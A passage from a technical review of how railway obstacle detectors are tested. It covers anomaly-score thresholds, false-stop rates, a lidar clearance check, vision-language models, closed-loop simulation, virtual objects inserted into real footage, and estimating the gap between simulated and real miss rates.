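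A newer method, PixOOD, makes the threshold easier to interpret. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, adapted it for on-board computers and tested it on railway images. It works as follows:

1. A general image model turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers.
2. For each of 19 classes in RailSem19, the system calculates how strongly the patch resembles the class and how far it is from the nearest of 1,000 typical examples.
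3. It compares these two values with those of normal patches of the class. The result, F, is the share of normal patches that look at least as unusual.
4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest F over all classes.

A score of 0.99 therefore means that at most 1% of normal patches in each class look as unusual as the scored patch. As long as the railway resembles the training images, testers can set the threshold by the share of normal patches they are willing to flag. This controls false alarms, but testers can't use it to work out how many obstacles they will miss.

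De Martino and colleagues used a test set from *OSDaR-AR* (Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026), which adds a virtual person, rock, fallen tree, cow, horse or elephant to three real sequences from Hamburg. The table shows two versions of PixOOD that use different general image models. The third column gives the share of normal pixels that the system flags when the threshold is low enough to find 95% of obstacle pixels. The last column gives the speed on an embedded computer.

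| Version and image width | AP | Normal pixels flagged | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, 1,792 pixels | 56.8 | 29.8% | not reported |
| DINOv2, 1,792 pixels | 43.6 | 30.1% | not reported |
| DINOv2, 896 pixels | 46.8 | 31.6% | 35.5 |
| DINOv2, 640 pixels | 39.5 | 37.4% | 75.1 |
| DINOv3, 640 pixels | 10.6 | 56.4% | 46.0 |

Even the best version flags 30% of normal pixels. If the obstacle covers 0.1% of the image, only about one flagged pixel in 300 belongs to it. Smaller images are faster to process, but shrinking them from their original 2,464 pixels to 640 reduces a person 15 pixels tall to 4 pixels, well below the size of a single patch.

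The scoring rule may be part of the problem. A patch gets a high score only if it fits no known class, and RailSem19's classes include people and vegetation. A fallen tree may look like normal vegetation despite being in the wrong place. De Martino and colleagues don't give results for each object, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

Restricting the search to the track should also help. In a test on road images, a detector trained on city streets had an average precision (AP) of 87.5 when only the road area was scored and 0.2 when the whole image was. There is no matching comparison for railways. A system that searches only the track depends on knowing exactly where the track is.

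### From flagged frames to stops per hour

De Martino and colleagues aim for 25 frames a second, or 90,000 an hour. If a complete system wrongly reported an obstacle in 0.1% of frames of clear track, it would do so in 90 frames an hour, even though that error rate would look excellent in most image tests.

Requiring three reports in a row would almost eliminate false stops if errors were independent, but real errors tend to persist. A patch of sand, for example, looks unusual in every frame until the train has passed it. With independent errors, the chance of three in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so the train would stop needlessly about once in 11,000 hours. If the errors instead come in runs of 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds, the 90 wrong frames per hour form three runs, and the train still stops three times.

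A more useful starting point is the number of false stops a railway can accept. A limit of one per 1,000 hours allows one run of errors in 90 million frames, at 25 frames per second. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of video of clear track, but this is easy to record. Testers could set the threshold to meet the limit and then measure the miss rate for held-out objects at the same threshold. None of the experiments described here does this. Bouketta and colleagues find that developers of reconstruction methods typically set thresholds by rule of thumb. Only 7.4% of the studies they reviewed report the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events better than accuracy does.

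### Checking the clearance gauge for anything solid

The lidar check that Schäfer and Cichon tested with cubes raises an alarm if enough points lie close together inside the clearance gauge. It has no trained classes, so testers don't have to keep any objects out of the training data. They vary size, shape, height and surface instead. The minimum number of points takes the place of the anomaly threshold.

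The number of lidar points an object returns falls quickly with distance. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are 17 cm apart at 100 m, and a 0.5 m box returns about eight points. At 250 m, the box returns one or two. To avoid braking for stray echoes from rain, the system might require five points, in which case it can detect the box up to about 128 m away. A train travelling at 48 km/h can stop within that distance. Lowering the minimum to two points extends the range to about 200 m but makes false alarms from rain and snow more likely.

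The check can also miss a steel plate lying flat between the rails, and it can't distinguish a rock from a tall weed or an empty cardboard box. It is therefore a good complement to a trained detector on slow trains, but not a replacement for long-range detection. Testers could try the check and the detector on the same scenes, because Nesti and colleagues also added their virtual objects to the lidar data.

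### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions about images in ordinary language. Because it has learned from a wide range of pictures and text, it may recognise a sofa on the track even if no railway dataset contains one. *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such models, with 20,000 questions about 10,000 single images from RailSem19 and RailGoerl24, and 1,168 questions about 584 video clips from RailGoerl24. Half of the questions are multiple-choice.

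The model Qwen-VL-Max wrote the questions and reference answers. People checked all the video questions and a sample of 1,000 others, and more than 95% of that sample passed. A related model, Qwen3-Max, then graded the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also combined a vision-language model with a conventional detector. The detector tracks objects and produces a log, which the larger model receives with a few selected frames. The table shows the results on video. A higher hallucination score means the model's output contained less invented material, and a token is a word or part of a word.

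| Model | Multiple-choice answers correct | Overall score | Hallucination score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 alone | 67.2% | 60.6 | 53.8 | 5.8 |
| InternVL3.5 with detector | 75.4% | 67.9 | 71.4 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-VL alone | 84.4% | 71.0 | 71.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL with detector | 84.9% | 76.6 | 81.2 | 10.3 |

The detector clearly helped InternVL3.5. The comparison between InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL is less reliable, because models from Qwen3-VL's family wrote the reference answers and graded the reasoning.

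In one of the paper's examples, a bicycle lies across a rail. The detector logged "No objects" for all 20 frames, but the vision-language model found the bicycle and described it as an immediate hazard. This shows that such a model can catch something a detector misses, but not how often, because one success in one trial is statistically compatible with a success rate of 5%, and the researchers picked this example as an illustration.

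The model also had a hint, because when more than 80% of the log entries are empty, the system tells it that the detector is unreliable and often misses "Bicycles, Rocks, Debris". On an open line, most logs will be empty because the track is clear, so the model would receive this warning nearly all the time. Testers need to know how often the model falsely reports an obstacle after the warning. Zhang and colleagues don't report this rate, and the hallucination score can't replace it because that score is a grade for the reasoning in the model's answers.

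The model's descriptions of movement also need checking. The video clips come from RailGoerl24, where, as Nesti and colleagues note, the locomotive was often standing still or reversing away from people. If it was doing either in the bicycle clip, the images gave no basis for the model's statement that the train would inevitably reach the bicycle. In another example, the model's output cites the log as evidence that a person is moving right, but the printed part of the log shows the person moving left.

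The combined systems also take several seconds to answer. The answer about the bicycle is about 100 words, or roughly 125 tokens, which at the speeds in the table would take about 7 seconds with InternVL3.5 and 12 with Qwen3-VL. In 12 seconds, a train at 40 km/h travels 134 m, more than its stopping distance of 88 m. At 100 km/h it travels 336 m, so it would need 887 m to stop instead of 551 m. A shorter answer or a faster model would reduce the delay, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is still a practical obstacle. For now, such a model seems better suited to helping remote staff decide whether a stopped train can move again, where a few seconds matter much less.

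### Are held-out objects really unknown?

In almost all these tests, developers can only hold out objects they have thought of, and those objects may resemble the training data more than a truly unexpected one would.

The experiments partly support the idea that detectors handle new objects better when they resemble the training data. Brucker and colleagues' network was never trained on images of obstacles on a track, but its "not track" photographs came from ImageNet, which contains many of the same kinds of animals, vehicles and furniture as the test. Guo and Rambach's detector, trained on polygons, did well on boards and cubes, which have similar outlines, but much worse on branches. The branches may simply be harder to see, so this result isn't conclusive. Testers usually can't establish which objects are new to a vision-language model because they can't inspect all its training data,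 though a bicycle certainly isn't new to it.

Nesti and colleagues' 1,800 frames contain only six different objects in three places, and some of the same researchers tested PixOOD on these frames.

Held-out tests are still worth running because a failure is informative even when a pass isn't. A detector that misses an unfamiliar parcel is unlikely to do better with stranger objects. Developers can make a pass more convincing by leaving whole groups of objects out of the training data. For example, they could train one version without any animals and another without any vehicles, then measure how much each version's performance drops on the missing group.

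Better still, an independent tester could choose the objects after the developer has finished the system, and keep them secret. The tester should include awkward ones, such as a rock the colour of ballast, a flat metal plate and a tangle of wire. Running the detector in shadow mode on ordinary trains avoids relying on a person's choice of objects, but real obstacles are so rare that collecting enough of them could take years.

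## Testing in simulation and with virtual objects in real footage

Many of the scenes testers need, such as a truck lying across the track on a wet night, are too rare to record and too dangerous to stage. Testers can instead render the whole scene on a computer or add a virtual obstacle to real footage. Rendering more of the scene lets them vary more of it, but they also have to assume more about what real sensors would record.

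| Method | What is real | What testers can vary | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered world | the software under test, and often the track layout | anything they can model, including weather, obstacles and speed | surfaces, light, sensors and brakes behave as they do on a real train |
| Virtual object in real footage | also the background, the weather and the sensor noise | the object's type, size and position | the object is in the right place and looks as if the camera had recorded it |
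| Staged object on real track | everything except the reason why the object is there | a few objects, speeds and times of day | the dummy and the test site resemble real people and the real line |

Rendering also produces exact labels at any distance, because the simulator stores the position of every object it draws. In real images, annotators can overlook a distant person.

### A rendered stretch of the Hamburg S-Bahn

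Deutsche Bahn and the French railway SNCF rendered the S-Bahn line between Rothenburgsort and Bergedorf for the R2DATO project (Neumaier, Garcia Olivares and colleagues, 2025, *D7.3*). They put virtual copies of a camera and a lidar on a model of a French train, and calculated the sun's position from the date, time and location.

The team based its list of obstacles on incident reports and train drivers' accounts. It includes a supermarket trolley like one that a train hit in Lower Saxony in 2022, and rocks like those that derailed a train in 2024. The team also discussed an escaped giraffe, because SNCF wants to be able to prove that a system can detect any hazardous object, however improbable.

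Computing power limited what the team could simulate. At full resolution, the three cameras each produced 30 images a second. Each image was about 15 MB, so the total was 1.35 GB per second, and the simulation lagged. For most recordings, the team reduced the image width from 2,896 to 1,544 pixels, which shrinks a person 15 pixels tall to 8. All the obstacles stood still, and the team left rain, fog and a comparison with real data to future work. Twelve of the 16 pairwise tests listed earlier include rain or snow, so this version of the simulator could not run them.

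### How a closed loop works

In a closed-loop simulation, the system's decisions move the virtual train and so change what its sensors record next, whereas a recording stays the same whatever the detector reports. Such a simulation makes some faults much easier to judge. For example, a detector might report an obstacle in short bursts, half of the time, and the train might brake only during those bursts. Its average deceleration would halve, so its stopping distance from 40 km/h would double from 88 m to 176 m, which an image score would not show.

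Schäfer and Cichon built a closed loop for a shunting locomotive in a model of the Munich North yard. It repeats five steps:

1. The graphics program Unreal Engine 5 draws the 3D scene around the locomotive's current position.
2. Sensor models turn the scene into the data that a lidar, a colour camera and a satellite positioning receiver would produce there.
3. The system under test, an open-source driving program called KaITrain, processes these data. It groups nearby lidar points into clusters for the clearance-gauge check described earlier, then decides whether the locomotive should keep going or stop.
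4. A braking model receives the target speed and the distance left to reach it, and calculates the locomotive's actual speed.
5. The graphics program uses this speed to move the locomotive, and the cycle starts again.

An error in any part of the simulation can change the result. If the braking model uses a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² but slippery rails allow only 0.5 m/s², the real stopping distance from 40 km/h is 123 m instead of 88 m. A locomotive that stops 20 m short of an obstacle in the simulation would then hit it in reality.

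Testers can easily overlook computing time. If the simulator waits for the driving program to finish before moving the train, even very slow software seems to respond instantly, so testers have to add the delay themselves.

### What 56 runs in a shunting yard revealed

Schäfer and Cichon divide an operational design domain (ODD) into small parts, which they call micro-ODDs, and start with the easiest. This one contains a single task, driving from a dead-end track to track 112 under a clear sky between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They split the route wherever something new appears. It starts with straight track up to a signal, then has a switch where a track branches off to the right, a switch where one branches off to the left, and a last switch before the target track. If the locomotive passes the test on the straight track but fails at the next switch, the switch is the obvious place to look for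 the cause.

The plain cubes stand for all obstacles. Their edges range from 0.5 m, which earlier projects treated as the smallest object that a system must detect, to 3 m, roughly the height and width of a freight wagon. Schäfer and Cichon consider machine-learning classifiers not yet ready for approval, so they want the locomotive to detect only whether something is there. They tested each of eight route variations with six cube sizes and once without a cube, for a total of 56 runs.

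The program detected cubes smaller than 2 m on the locomotive's own track without problems. Detection became intermittent at about 2 m, and the program failed to recognise larger cubes at all. Few testers would look for this fault, because they would expect small obstacles to be harder to detect. Schäfer and Cichon attribute it to the clustering algorithm's default parameters but don't specify which one. The cause may be an upper limit on the number of points in a cluster, which many such algorithms have. At the same distance, the front of a 3 m cube returns 36 times as many lidar points as the front of a 0.5 m cube. Because the cubes grew in width, height and depth together, it is unclear from these runs whether a long, low obstacle would cause the same failure.

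The locomotive also stopped for cubes that stood safely on a neighbouring track. The cause was KaITrain's map, which describes 1.5 km of track with only 27 points and so cuts across the curves. If the points are evenly spaced, they are about 58 m apart. Halfway between two points a distance s apart on a curve of radius r, the straight line joining them is about s²/(8r) from the real track. For a radius of 200 m, for example, that is 2.1 m. The program therefore checked a clearance gauge that lay partly in the wrong place. In these runs the error caused a false stop, but it could also make the program overlook an obstacle on the locomotive's own track.

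When the path was clear, the locomotive entered track 112 correctly but didn't stop there as it should have. KaITrain can stop for obstacles, but it had no function to compare its position with a target. In a smaller fault, the program recognised the signal correctly but reported the wrong signal setting in its status messages.

The simulation is convincing evidence of the map error and the missing stop function, because neither depends on how realistic the images are. The clustering fault depends on how many points the virtual lidar returns, so it needs to be checked with a real lidar. None of the runs measured robustness to weather, since the sky was always clear and the sun high. They also provide little evidence about detection range. In the first scenario the cube was only 10 m away, and a train braking at 0.7 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 13 km/h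 or less.

### Making a scripted car wait for the train

Road users make closed-loop tests harder to control. If a script makes a car block a level crossing for 15 seconds and the train arrives 20 seconds later than scripted, the crossing will be empty and the system will pass the test without having had to respond to an obstacle.

*A Scenario-Based Simulation Framework for Testing of Highly Automated Railway Systems* (Wild, Becker and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adapting the script to the train. Since a train can't leave its track, it can differ from the script only in timing. The software, which extends the open-source simulator OpenRails, compares the train's position with the script every 0.1 seconds and plays the script faster or slower to match. Once the critical part begins, the script runs at normal speed whatever the train does. Otherwise, the adjustments could hold the car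 back until the train made a mistake, or move it away in time to prevent one.

Wild and colleagues tried their timing method at a crossing without barriers, where the rules require a train to stop, sound its horn and proceed slowly if the road is clear. The train and the car stayed within 12 cm of their positions in the adapted script. A person watching the simulated camera image confirmed that the train waited for the car to leave. This shows that the timing method works, but it's a mild test of obstacle detection, because the train had to stop anyway and only needed its virtual lidar to decide when to start again. Wild and colleagues add that the simulator would have to be qualified under the railway software standard EN 50128 before anyone could use it for certification.

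In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues list nine requirements for simulators that test perception, and say they know of no tool that meets them all. For example, the virtual camera, lidar and radar must all record the same scene, and that scene must match the real map. They propose driving a train with sensors along the line that needs approval, building the fixed parts of the virtual world from the recordings, and adding moving hazards from scripts. This makes sense for railways because developers usually know exactly which line a train will use.

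### How to put a boulder into real footage

The dataset OSDaR-AR, published in February 2026, keeps the real images and renders only the obstacle. Nesti and colleagues started from OSDaR23, the Hamburg recordings described earlier, and worked in five stages:

1. They worked out the camera's position and direction for every frame. The recorded satellite and motion data drifted away from the track, so they located the rails in the lidar data and moved each position onto the centre line.
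2. They rebuilt a minimal version of the scene, with flat surfaces for platforms, boxes for rails and upright blocks for poles.
3. They placed an obstacle in this scene and rendered it with a virtual camera that followed the path of the real one. A second virtual camera produced a mask showing which pixels belonged to the obstacle.
4. They traced the laser beams to find the lidar points that the obstacle would have hidden, and changed the point cloud accordingly.
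5. They matched the obstacle's brightness to the footage, blurred it according to its distance, and used the mask to insert it into the real image.

The 1,800 frames mentioned earlier form 18 sequences of 100 frames, one for each combination of object and recording. No other OSDaR23 recordings show a train moving for that long. By contrast, the obstacles that Guo and Rambach pasted into images appear in single frames and have no lidar data, so testers can't use them to follow a train's approach to an obstacle.

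To measure the placement error, Nesti and colleagues marked a recognisable point, such as the top of a pole, by hand in the images from each recording. They then rendered a virtual sphere at the same point and measured its distance from the mark. The table gives the average error in pixels for three ways of locating the camera. "Lidar only" means estimating the train's movement by comparing successive point clouds.

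| Recording and camera | Original position data | Lidar only | Corrected to the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire site, standard | 81.3 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| Fire site, high resolution | 89.0 | 56.8 | 22.0 |
| Bergedorf station, standard | 63.7 | 43.9 | 60.1 |
| Bergedorf station, high resolution | 77.9 | 92.5 | 77.0 |
| Klein Flottbek station, standard | 49.3 | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| Klein Flottbek station, high resolution | 31.4 | 20.9 | 18.9 |

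Correcting the position to the track greatly reduced the error at the fire site but barely reduced it at Bergedorf. Some of the remaining error may come from the hand-made marks. Each figure applies to only one point in the scene, so the error could differ for an obstacle at another distance.

These errors are large enough to change a test result. With the camera assumed earlier, the rails are 72 pixels apart at 100 m. A sideways error of 60 pixels would move a boulder from the middle of the track to about half a metre outside the rail. A detector's AP score would hardly change, because the label moves with the boulder. But a system that correctly located the boulder beside the track would seem to have missed an obstacle on it. Testers can shift the inserted image by the measured error, as Nesti and colleagues suggest, but unless they also shift the lidar points, the boulder could appear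 in different places in the camera and lidar data.

The object also wobbles. After the correction, the size of the error changed by an average of 1.3 to 5.9 pixels from one frame to the next. The real wobble can be larger, since an object that jumps from 20 pixels left of its correct position to 20 pixels right has the same size of error in both frames. A detector that combines several frames might detect a wobbling boulder more easily than a still one, or might discard it as noise.

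The lidar data are approximate too. Six lidars at different places on the train recorded the original points, but the tracing treats them as a single lidar. Nesti and colleagues consider this acceptable because their obstacles stand directly in front of the train, where the front lidar matters most.

A detector could also respond to traces of the editing. The mask contains only the obstacle, so any shadow on the ballast is probably missing. Testers could check for this by inserting something harmless, such as a rendered patch of ballast, and seeing whether the detector reports it. If it does, some of its successes with virtual boulders may not be evidence that it can detect real ones.

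### Searching for failures

Testers can also let software choose the next test. After each run, a score measures how close the system came to failing, for example by the distance left between the train and the obstacle. An optimiser then slightly changes the conditions of the runs that came closest to failing and reruns the test. This finds failures much faster than working through a fixed list of tests if the conditions that nearly cause a failure are similar to those that do cause one.

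Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A search that doesn't account for likelihood may end in absurd conditions, such as a lens covered in mud during a cloudburst. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for ships and cites a well-known use of it on a system that prevents aircraft collisions.

 

In a simple version, each moment of a run brings a random disturbance x, such as noise in an image, with a known probability p(x). Among all the sequences that end in a failure, the search looks for the one with the highest value of

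p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T).

Suppose a detector misses a person after either ten slight disturbances in a row, each with a probability of 0.5, or a single sensor fault with a probability of one in a million. The ten disturbances together have a probability of about one in a thousand, so the search would report them first. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) applies this method to the perception systems of self-driving cars by disturbing their sensor data.

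Another road study, *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), generated 300 simulated scenes to expose weaknesses in Apollo, a driving program for cars. The researchers let some scenes continue and observed eight collisions. In one type of failure, Apollo detected a pedestrian only intermittently, like the flickering cubes in Munich, and the car hit the pedestrian half a second after detection.

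*Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a train can move only along the track and that the interlocking already prevents collisions with other trains. These limits should make it easier to search for failures in simulation than it is for road vehicles, but there seems to be no published study that steers a closed-loop railway simulator towards failures.

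The closest railway example alters real images. *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition* (Otte, Yang and Oswan, 2024) tested a Siemens model that marks the track in RailSem19 images. An optimiser selected six of 12 effects, such as blur, rain and noise, and set their order and strength. The choice and order alone allow 665,280 combinations. To rule out trivial failures, the researchers limited each setting of an effect so that it alone lowered the model's average overlap score by only about 1%. They sorted the images into 30 groups and searched for the worst combination for each group. The search took about 20 hours for a group of 300 images.

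The combinations lowered the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.65. The score fell most for images taken at night or in tunnels, and results were also often poor when a windscreen wiper was in view. Blur appeared in the worst combination for every group, so it would be sensible to test focus and vibration next.

The size of these losses should be interpreted with some caution, because Otte and colleagues averaged the overlap over three confidence thresholds, the highest of which was 0.99. A model that still marked every track pixel correctly, but with a confidence of 0.95, would lose a third of its score. Some combinations also included zooming and padding, which weather does not cause. Finding the track is also only a preliminary step in detecting obstacles, though an error there can make the system check the wrong area.

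The share of failures in a search overstates the system's real failure rate, because the search deliberately runs most of its tests in conditions where the system does badly. Suppose a detector misses half of all obstacles in bad conditions, which make up 1% of real approaches, and 0.1% in all other conditions. Its true miss rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. A search that does 90% of its runs in the bad conditions would record misses in about 45% of all its runs. A search that was better at finding failures would give an even higher figure for the same detector.

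The re-weighting described earlier can correct for this if testers know how much more often they tested each condition than it occurs in service. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists it as a way to speed up tests of self-driving cars. In the example, each run in the bad conditions would count for 0.01/0.9, or about a ninetieth of its original weight. The correction is much harder when an optimiser picks each run based on earlier results, because the runs then have no fixed probabilities. Re-weighting also can't account for failures in conditions the search never reached.

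A search can also find faults in the simulator instead of the detector. If virtual snow has an unrealistic texture that confuses the model, an optimiser will repeatedly select it because it scores well. Before changing a detector in response to such a failure, developers should try to reproduce the failure with real sensors, at least in a form that is safe to stage.

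## How far a simulated result predicts a real one

A detector that misses 2% of people in a simulator might miss 2%, 5% or 20% of people on real track. The simulation gap is the difference between how a system behaves on simulated inputs and how it behaves on the matching real ones. Testers need to know its size before they can use a simulated result as evidence about a real train.

Most research on synthetic railway data examines whether such data help to train a model, not whether a simulated test result predicts a real one. R2DATO's *Perform Simulation with Initial Implementation of the Data Factory* (2024), from the project that rendered the Hamburg S-Bahn line, describes synthetic sensor data as essential for both training and validation. Unrealistic images are less of a problem in training, because developers can then check on real images whether the model has improved. A test run only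 in simulation has no such check, so the simulated scenes have to cause the same failures as real ones would.

### Synthetic images as training data

In *ContRail*, Alexandrescu, Petec and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make new railway pictures, each drawn to fit one of RailSem19's pixel-by-pixel masks. They then trained a network to mark the rails and tested it on 500 real images. The score is the overlap with the annotators' labels, from 0 to 100, averaged over three runs.

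| Real images | Generated images | Scenes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | none | 3,000 | 78.5 |
| none | 3,000 | the same 3,000 | 78.3 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | the same 3,000, each in both forms | 80.2 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500, each in both forms | 78.4 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000, first half real | 77.5 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000, second half real | 75.6 |

Generated images alone did almost as well as real ones, but the generator had learned from 6,800 real RailSem19 images, more than twice as many as the 3,000 its images replaced. Those 6,800 may have included some of the 500 test images. The gain of 1.7 points from using both forms is hard to interpret because the network went through its training images 40 times in every run, so it got twice as much training with 6,000 images as with 3,000. Alexandrescu and colleagues didn't train a network on 1,500 real images alone, so it's unclear whether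 the generated images contributed anything in the last three rows.

Rendered images helped in training mainly when real ones were scarce. In *SynDRA*, D'Amico, Nesti and colleagues rendered four railway landscapes, each 4 km square, using public maps. They took two networks pretrained on street scenes and trained them further on a few real RailSem19 images, with or without 200 rendered ones. In tests on 5,000 other real images, adding the rendered images clearly improved results when the training set had only 15 or 25 real images, but made little difference when it had 50.

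In a second experiment, the network had to mark the track on which the train was running. Here the rendered images helped as long as there were fewer than about 2,000 real ones. The network was trained on RailSem19 but tested on OSDaR23, and D'Amico and colleagues point out that their rendered images look much more like OSDaR23 than RailSem19's very varied pictures do. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how closely the rendered images resemble the railway where the network will be used. D'Amico and colleagues also rendered rain and fog, but left the detailed analysis of low visibility to later work.

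More recent research has moved from marking the track to detecting objects. *Towards Railway Domain Adaptation for LiDAR-based 3D Detection* (Diaz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rendered dataset with boxes around the objects and examines how to transfer detectors from simulation and from roads to railways. Nesti and colleagues, several of whom worked on these datasets, wrote in February 2026 that rendered railway data could not completely replace real data.

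None of this shows how far a tester can trust a simulated test. A model trained with rendered images could score ten points higher on real track and still miss far more people there than in the simulator.

### Comparing the sensor data

The simplest way to measure the simulation gap is to record a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator and compare the data. *TrainSim* (D’Amico, Marinoni and colleagues, 2023) did this with a lidar on a small robot facing a courtyard wall. The root-mean-square difference between the simulated and real points was 3.5 cm, which is about the lidar's own precision. This figure excludes the pavement, which was uneven but had been modelled as flat. With the pavement included and some artificial sensor noise added, the difference was 8.1 cm.

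This is good evidence that the virtual lidar gets distances right, at least to a wall in a courtyard. At long range on a railway, it matters more whether the lidar detects an echo at all, which depends on the echo's strength. D'Amico and colleagues could compare simulated and real echo strengths only by eye, because the manufacturer doesn't fully explain how the lidar adjusts its readings. Their model of echo strength also leaves out humidity and air density.

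*Mind the domain gap* (Duc, Lai and colleagues, May 2025), a road study, is the most detailed comparison of this kind and uses real and simulated lidar scans of the same streets. A van with laser scanners had recorded about 100 million points in the centre of Ingolstadt, and modellers had used this scan to build a detailed virtual copy. The researchers drove a virtual lidar through the copy and recorded a similar number of points. They used the same streets because the gap between simulation and reality is often measured by training a model in an invented city and testing it on real streets, which they argue mixes flaws in the simulator with differences between the two places.

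Simulated surfaces typically lay about 4 cm from the real ones, but the overlap between the simulated and real point clouds was only 29%. Duc and colleagues calculated the overlap by dividing the space into 0.5 m cubes and comparing which cubes each class of object occupied. When they moved the simulated points by 10 cm, the overlap fell to 3%, so a small alignment error can look like a large difference between simulation and reality.

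Neither figure covers people or vehicles, because the virtual city contained none. The comparison also left out the road surface and trees, which the virtual copy had simplified too much. A railway version of this test would have to include obstacles, because a simulator that reproduces platforms and masts well can still reproduce a person lying on the track poorly.

Duc and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two point clouds and tested them on real scans. The better of their two models scored 0.45 after training on real data, 0.46 after training on a half-and-half mixture and 0.29 after training on simulated data alone. They conclude that the mixture performs about as well as real data. However, their scores for individual classes after real-only training average 0.50, so the mixture may have been slightly worse. These results measure how useful the simulated data are for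 training, not whether a model would fail on the same objects in the real and simulated versions of a street. They also can't be used to assess the detection of people, because the score for pedestrians was zero with every mixture, including purely real data.

Results can also differ between two real sensors. Duc and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's score fell from 76.5% to 32.0% when it was given scans from a moving laser scanner instead of a stationary one. A simulator therefore has to imitate the specific sensor on the train, in its actual position. In Ingolstadt, the survey company hadn't disclosed its sensor settings or the van's exact path, so the researchers had to estimate both. Railway testers should find this easier, because they know their own sensors and a train can only follow the track.

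Differences in labelling can also look like a simulation gap, because the same box drawn around an object could count as correct under one dataset's labels and wrong under the other's. *Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025), another road study, trained a lidar detector in a simulator and tested it on real streets. The simulator's boxes around cars were looser than those in the real dataset, so the researchers shortened each box by 0.2 m plus a quarter of the distance between the box and the points inside it. If that distance was 0.8 m, for example, the box became 0.4 m shorter. The researchers found such adjustments crucial for high precision on real data.

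Marcus and colleagues also had to change the virtual lidar. In its basic form, its beams stopped at window glass, which real beams can pass through, and it received an echo from every surface it hit. In a railway simulation, the second flaw would mean that the loss of echoes from wet rails was not reproduced.

For images, researchers often use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures. A lower value means the sets are more alike. The best value in *ContRail* was 16.5, but Alexandrescu and colleagues found the images with a value of 20.5 more realistic and used those for training. They think this is because RailSem19 contains blurred and dark pictures, so blurrier generated images match it better. They warn that FID isn't reliable for safety-critical applications.

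### Comparing reports and misses

A detector may give different results on real and simulated sensor data even when the data are similar, because it may react to a detail that similarity measures barely reflect. Testers therefore also need to run the same detector on a real recording and a simulation of the same place, obstacle, light and train movement, and compare the outputs.

It is useful to compare the distances at which the detector first reports an obstacle steadily in the simulator and on the real track. The same gap between them can be harmless at one speed and dangerous at another. Suppose the detector first reports a person steadily at 180 m in the simulator and at 140 m on the real track. Ignoring reaction time, a train at 40 km/h needs 88 m to stop, so it stops in time in both cases. At 54 km/h and the same deceleration, it needs 161 m, so it stops in time in the simulator but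 hits the person on the real track.

In the closest railway experiment, D'Amico, Marinoni and Buttazzo (2024) ran the same algorithm in a virtual railway and a real one (*A Comparative Analysis of Visual Odometry in Virtual and Real-World Railways Environments*). The algorithm works out a camera's movement and maps its surroundings. It doesn't detect obstacles, so the experiment can't show whether a detector that misses an obstacle in simulation would also miss it on a real railway.

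For obstacle detection, the most useful comparison is which scenes the detector misses. The table shows an invented example with 200 matched scenes, each containing one obstacle.

| | Missed in simulation | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in reality | 4 | 6 |
| Found in reality | 1 | 189 |

The two versions agree in 193 of the 200 scenes (96.5%), but most of the agreement comes from easy scenes in which the detector finds the obstacle both times. The simulation reproduced only four of the ten real misses. Similar numbers of misses can also be misleading. If the detector missed ten scenes in each version but never the same scene in both, the average gap would be zero, yet the simulation would have predicted none of the real misses.

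There seems to be no published study that compares a railway obstacle detector's misses scene by scene in this way.

### Correcting a simulated miss rate

Testers can use matched scenes to correct the result of a much larger simulation. The corrected estimate is

miss rate in the large simulation + (real miss rate − simulated miss rate in the matched scenes).

Suppose the same detector misses 2.0% of the obstacles in 10,000 simulated scenes. In the 200 matched scenes, it misses ten obstacles in reality (5.0%) and five in simulation (2.5%). The corrected estimate of its real miss rate is 2.0% + (5.0% − 2.5%) = 4.5%.

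To see how precise this is, let n be the number of matched scenes, b the number missed only in reality and c the number missed only in simulation. The standard error of the measured gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With n = 200, b = 6 and c = 1, this is 1.31 percentage points. Adding the small uncertainty from the 10,000 simulated scenes and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.6 points. The estimate is 4.5% ± 2.6 points, compared with 5.0% ± 3.0 points from the 200 real scenes alone. These margins are approximate because there are so few misses.

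The 10,000 simulated scenes improved the precision only slightly. A million would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 matched scenes. The number of shared misses matters much more, as these variations of the example show. In the last row, the large simulation has a miss rate of 4.5% instead of 2.0%, which keeps the estimate the same.

| Misses in 200 matched scenes | Estimate | 95% margin | Real scenes alone needed for this margin |
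|---|---|---|---|
| no simulation, 10 real | 5.0% | 3.0 points | 200 |
| 10 real, 5 simulated, none shared | 4.5% | 3.8 points | about 130 |
| 10 real, 5 simulated, 4 shared | 4.5% | 2.6 points | about 270 |
| 10 real, 5 simulated, 5 shared | 4.5% | 2.2 points | about 380 |
| 10 real, 10 simulated, 9 shared | 4.5% | 1.4 points | about 870 |

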